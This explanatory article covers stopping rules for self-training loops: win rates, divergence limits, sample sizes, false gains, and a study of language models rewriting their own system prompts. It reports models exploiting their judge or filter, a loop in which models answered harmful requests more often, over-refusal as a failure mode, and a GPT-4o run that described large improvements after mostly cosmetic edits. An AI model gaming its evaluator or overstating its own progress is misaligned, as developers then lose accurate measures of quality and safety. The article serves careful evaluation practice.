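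Across eight benchmarks, each with its own loop, the average final score was 73.7 when the agent could change the measure and 66.4 when it couldn't, with similar amounts of added data. However, the new measures also led the agent to add different training data, so better measurement alone may not explain the whole difference. The method also can't show in advance whether a more informative measure exists. Still, breaking down the failures requires few resources and is worth doing before stopping a loop because of a plateau.

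### Win rates, distance and independent judges

A model that wins less than 50 per cent of comparisons with the previous round's model has become worse. But a model can beat its predecessor without making much overall progress. One Qwen model won 61 per cent of comparisons with its previous version in a round that barely raised its win rate against the original model. Comparing every round with the same opponent avoids this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used human-written answers as the opponent and found that win rates rose and then fell as models moved further from the original.

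Ties can also trigger the rule by mistake. In one comparison by Wang, Hou and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the rewritten summaries 45 per cent of the time and the originals 24 per cent. The rewrites won almost twice as often as they lost, but their win rate was still below 50 per cent. Counting each tie as half a win raises it to 60 per cent.

The choice of judge also matters. After each round, *S-SPPO* (2026) carries forward the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the highest win rate on held-out prompts. The judge is PairRM, which also ranks the answers used for training. Held-out prompts can show whether the model has memorised the training prompts, but not whether it has learned to exploit PairRM.

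KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the original, but not whether it has improved, so a developer has to know where true quality peaks to set a good limit on divergence. In the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted in their 2022 study of overoptimisation, true quality peaks at a divergence of α²/(4β²) for best-of-n selection and e^{2(α/β−1)} for reinforcement learning, where α and β are fitted coefficients.

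With the earlier illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the limit for best-of-n is 4 nats. Repeated best-of-4 selection exceeds this limit in round four, so the developer would keep the model from round three, which has a true score of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.00. If the developer had underestimated β as 0.2, the limit would be 6.25 nats, and the loop would run for five rounds and end with a true score of 0.95.

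A divergence limit can't replace a trusted judge, because estimating α and β requires the judge's scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies often did not examine how much divergence a given set of preference data can support. A limit may also work for a larger model, since Gao and colleagues found that language models of different sizes reached their best true scores at similar divergences. Penalising divergence was less useful in their reinforcement-learning experiments, where it raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the true score.

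An independent judge is the most direct way to detect falling quality, but it can make the same mistakes as the filter, especially if both were trained on similar data. It also detects a decline only after a worse model has been trained, so the developer has to keep earlier checkpoints. A judge that measures only quality would have missed the loss of safety in Absolute-Zero, where mathematics scores rose as the models answered harmful requests more often.

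### A combined rule

These weaknesses suggest a stopping rule that combines several measures. The rule is pieced together from the evidence, and no study has tested it as a whole.

- Before the first round, the developer chooses a measure of quality that plays no part in the filtering. They also set limits on diversity, the unsafe rate and over-refusal.
- After each round, the loop continues only if quality has risen by more than the measurement error and the other three measures are within their limits.
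- Otherwise, the developer returns to the last checkpoint that met all the conditions.

Setting the limits beforehand makes it harder to excuse a loss of safety after seeing a large gain in quality. The limits should stay the same throughout the loop. If each round only had to be nearly as safe as the one before, small losses could add up unnoticed.

The numbers in the following table are invented. The developer requires the model to keep at least 85 per cent of its original diversity, with an unsafe rate of at most 2 per cent and an over-refusal rate of at most 6 per cent.

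| Round | Filter's score | Independent quality score | Win rate against previous round | KL divergence (nats) | Diversity | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | – | 0 | 100% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 64% | 0.6 | 96% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 77.0 | 70.0 | 58% | 1.8 | 92% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 81.0 | 71.5 | 53% | 3.2 | 87% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 83.0 | 70.5 | 48% | 4.5 | 80% | 1.9% | 11.0% |
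| 5 | 82.8 | 68.0 | 44% | 5.9 | 72% | 2.6% | 14.0% |

The models from rounds 1 and 2 meet all the conditions. The round 3 model has the highest quality but refuses too many harmless requests, so the developer stops there and returns to the round 2 model. A developer who relied only on a fixed limit of three rounds, a divergence limit of 4 nats, the win rate or the independent quality score would have chosen the round 3 model. A developer who waited for the filter's score to stop rising would have run all five rounds and kept the round 4 model, which is worse than the round 3 model on every measure except that score.

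Returning to round 2 lowers quality by 1.5 points. A developer who wants to regain those points could continue from round 2 with a changed loop, for example one that adds harmless prompts resembling the harmful ones.

Stopping the loop whenever quality isn't rising can end it too soon, because gains may be small at first, while good outputs are rare. If the safety limits still hold, the developer can keep the earlier checkpoint and run another round or two as a check. In the network-design experiment, researchers ran four extra rounds to confirm the plateau. For image generators, Xie and Hu recommend tracking precision and recall as well as FID.

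### How many samples does each decision need?

A test that finds no unsafe outputs only puts an upper limit on the unsafe rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 samples and a true rate of 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, so a clean result excludes only rates above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Excluding rates above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 samples.

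Comparing two models usually takes more. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of samples needed from each model is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Decision | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Tell an over-refusal rate of 10% from 5% | 430 per model |
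| Tell an unsafe rate of 2% from 1% | 2,300 per model |
| Tell a win rate of 52% from 50% (no ties) | 4,900 comparisons |

These figures assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe outputs, distinguishing an unsafe rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent takes about 3,900 samples per model. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of samples needed. For example, if 1.1 per cent of prompts produce an unsafe output only from the new model, and 0.1 per cent only from the old one, about 950 prompts are enough.

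A prudent safety test requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit. If the rates in the five-round example came from 2,000 prompts each, round 2 had 22 unsafe outputs, and its 95 per cent interval reaches 1.7 per cent, which is below the 2 per cent limit. With only 300 prompts, three unsafe outputs would give a similar rate, but the interval would reach 2.9 per cent and the model would fail.

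### Gains that are only luck

Choosing the best of several checkpoints makes the winner look better than it is. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and each gets about 70 per cent of 500 questions right. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will on average be 2.4 points too high. With ten checkpoints, it will be 3.2 points too high.

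*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further causes of false gains. Testing over many rounds makes a false gain more likely to occur by chance, and reusing the same test questions lets later changes adapt to them. In the paper's experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. When the researchers always accepted the change with the best positive gain on a fixed set of 2,000 test examples, 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no real improvement. The test set overstated the final gain by 0.43 percentage points.

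Their own method, REUSE, accepted far fewer changes, made no false acceptances and achieved almost the same real improvement (7.02 points, against 7.04). It tells the program that proposes changes only whether each one was accepted, and demands stronger evidence as the rounds go on. The smallest improvement that it can reliably detect is about

$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

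where n is the number of test questions, d is the share on which the old and new versions differ, and δ is the error allowed for that comparison. Suppose each round produces one new checkpoint, the test has 2,000 questions, and successive checkpoints differ on a fifth of them. With an allowed error of 5 per cent for the whole loop, the smallest detectable gain is then 3.2 points in round 1. By round 5 it is 4.6 points if every earlier round passed. Since later gains are usually smaller, a developer may be unable to confirm them even when they are real.

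Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found an even larger share of false gains with a smaller test set. Over 30 rounds, they changed the instructions and tools around a language model but not its weights. When they accepted every change that scored higher on validation questions drawn from a pool of at most 200, 46 per cent of the accepted changes were not improvements. With their statistical test, TRUST, the figure was 3 per cent. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points without the test and 0.05 with it.

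The final results differed much less, with an average gain of 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for accepting every higher score. TRUST's formal guarantee also covers only changes that make the system at least 10 points worse, a tolerance the researchers chose. Stricter tests can block progress altogether. *SGM* (2025) assigns part of an overall error allowance to every attempted change, including failed ones. In experiments by Gao, Qi and Cui, one version of SGM accepted no changes and the other accepted only three across all its runs.

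A developer therefore needs a second test set that they don't use for any decision during the loop. They should use it once, after choosing the final checkpoint, to estimate that model's quality and safety. If they then use the result to choose a different checkpoint, they need a new test set to evaluate that one.

### Why later rounds need more samples

Quality may also stop rising because the training sets are too small. *Spend Wisely* explains this with a model that generates numbers around a mean θ, with fixed variance σ². The filter accepts a number x with probability e^{−x²/(2κ²)}, so it favours numbers close to zero, and a smaller κ makes it stricter. If it keeps nₜ numbers and their average becomes the new mean, then

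$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{\theta_t}{a}+\text{noise with variance }\frac{\sigma^2}{a\,n_t},\qquad a=1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa^2}.$$

Each round divides the earlier error by a but adds new sampling noise. With the same number of samples n in every round, the new noise never shrinks, and the variance of the mean settles at σ²a/(n(a² − 1)) instead of zero. Later rounds remove almost all the noise from early rounds but leave the last round's noise in full. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total number of samples and a starting mean that isn't too far from zero, the best schedule increases the number of samples by a factor of a per round.

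For a = 2, a developer with 3,100 samples could use 620 in each of five rounds, or start with 100 and double the number each round. Doubling gives 44 per cent less variance in the final mean than equal rounds do.

Even without a filter, enlarging the training set each round limits the damage. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that a loop trained only on its own unfiltered outputs can't avoid collapse if the number of samples stays fixed. Doubling the number each round keeps the error below twice that of the first model, according to the paper's bound. No increase can make the model better than the first one, because the loop receives no new information.

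Yang and colleagues tested different schedules on image denoising and mathematics. For denoising, a diffusion model removed noise from handwritten digits, and the filter favoured results close to the clean originals. The score is peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB); higher is better. For mathematics, Llama-3-8B wrote solutions to problems at three levels of difficulty, and the filter kept those with correct final answers. The table gives the best result from three constant schedules, the best from three that grew linearly, and the result of a selected exponential schedule.

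| Samples per round | Denoising, light noise | Denoising, heavier noise | Mathematics, easiest | Mathematics, middle | Mathematics, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.9 dB | 37.0 dB | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Constant | 44.2 dB | 39.9 dB | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Growing linearly | 44.6 dB | 40.3 dB | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Growing exponentially | 44.8 dB | 40.1 dB | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

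In denoising, the constant schedules matched the exponential one at first, then levelled off and eventually got worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The exponential schedule beat the best constant one in all five comparisons, but by a large margin only on the middle level of mathematics. The researchers also tuned the exponential schedule for denoising, which may have given it an advantage there.

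When quality plateaus, a developer can try one round with more samples before ending the loop. If quality rises again, the training set was probably too small. More samples won't correct a biased filter, though. That may take a new filter trained on the current model's outputs, as in the experiments with repeated reward-model training. Later rounds also take more compute if the number of samples keeps growing. The exponential schedule for mathematics started with 2,560 samples and doubled them each round, so a fifth round would use 40,960, more than the first four combined.

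### Letting the model decide

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts and let them decide when to stop. Each model had three runs under each of three instructions: to improve itself, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked. The weights never changed, so this is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning loops.

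For the runs about self-improvement, Stroganov also checked whether the new prompts were better than the ones they replaced. The same model answered a test question under both prompts, then judged the two answers without labels showing which prompt produced each one. Stroganov counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
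|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most runs had a limit of 20 versions, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and the model still didn't stop. In its notes, it described large improvements even when it had mostly replaced adjectives and section titles. GPT-5.1's prompts grew longer, and the judge often preferred the shorter answers that the old prompts produced.

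The Claude models usually stopped after a few versions. The comparisons suggest this was reasonable, because most of their gains came from the first version and their few later changes showed no overall benefit. But they stopped without strong evidence. None of the 631 notes on testing and stopping from all six models mentioned the possibility that a difference between two prompts was due to chance, and no model repeated a test to check.
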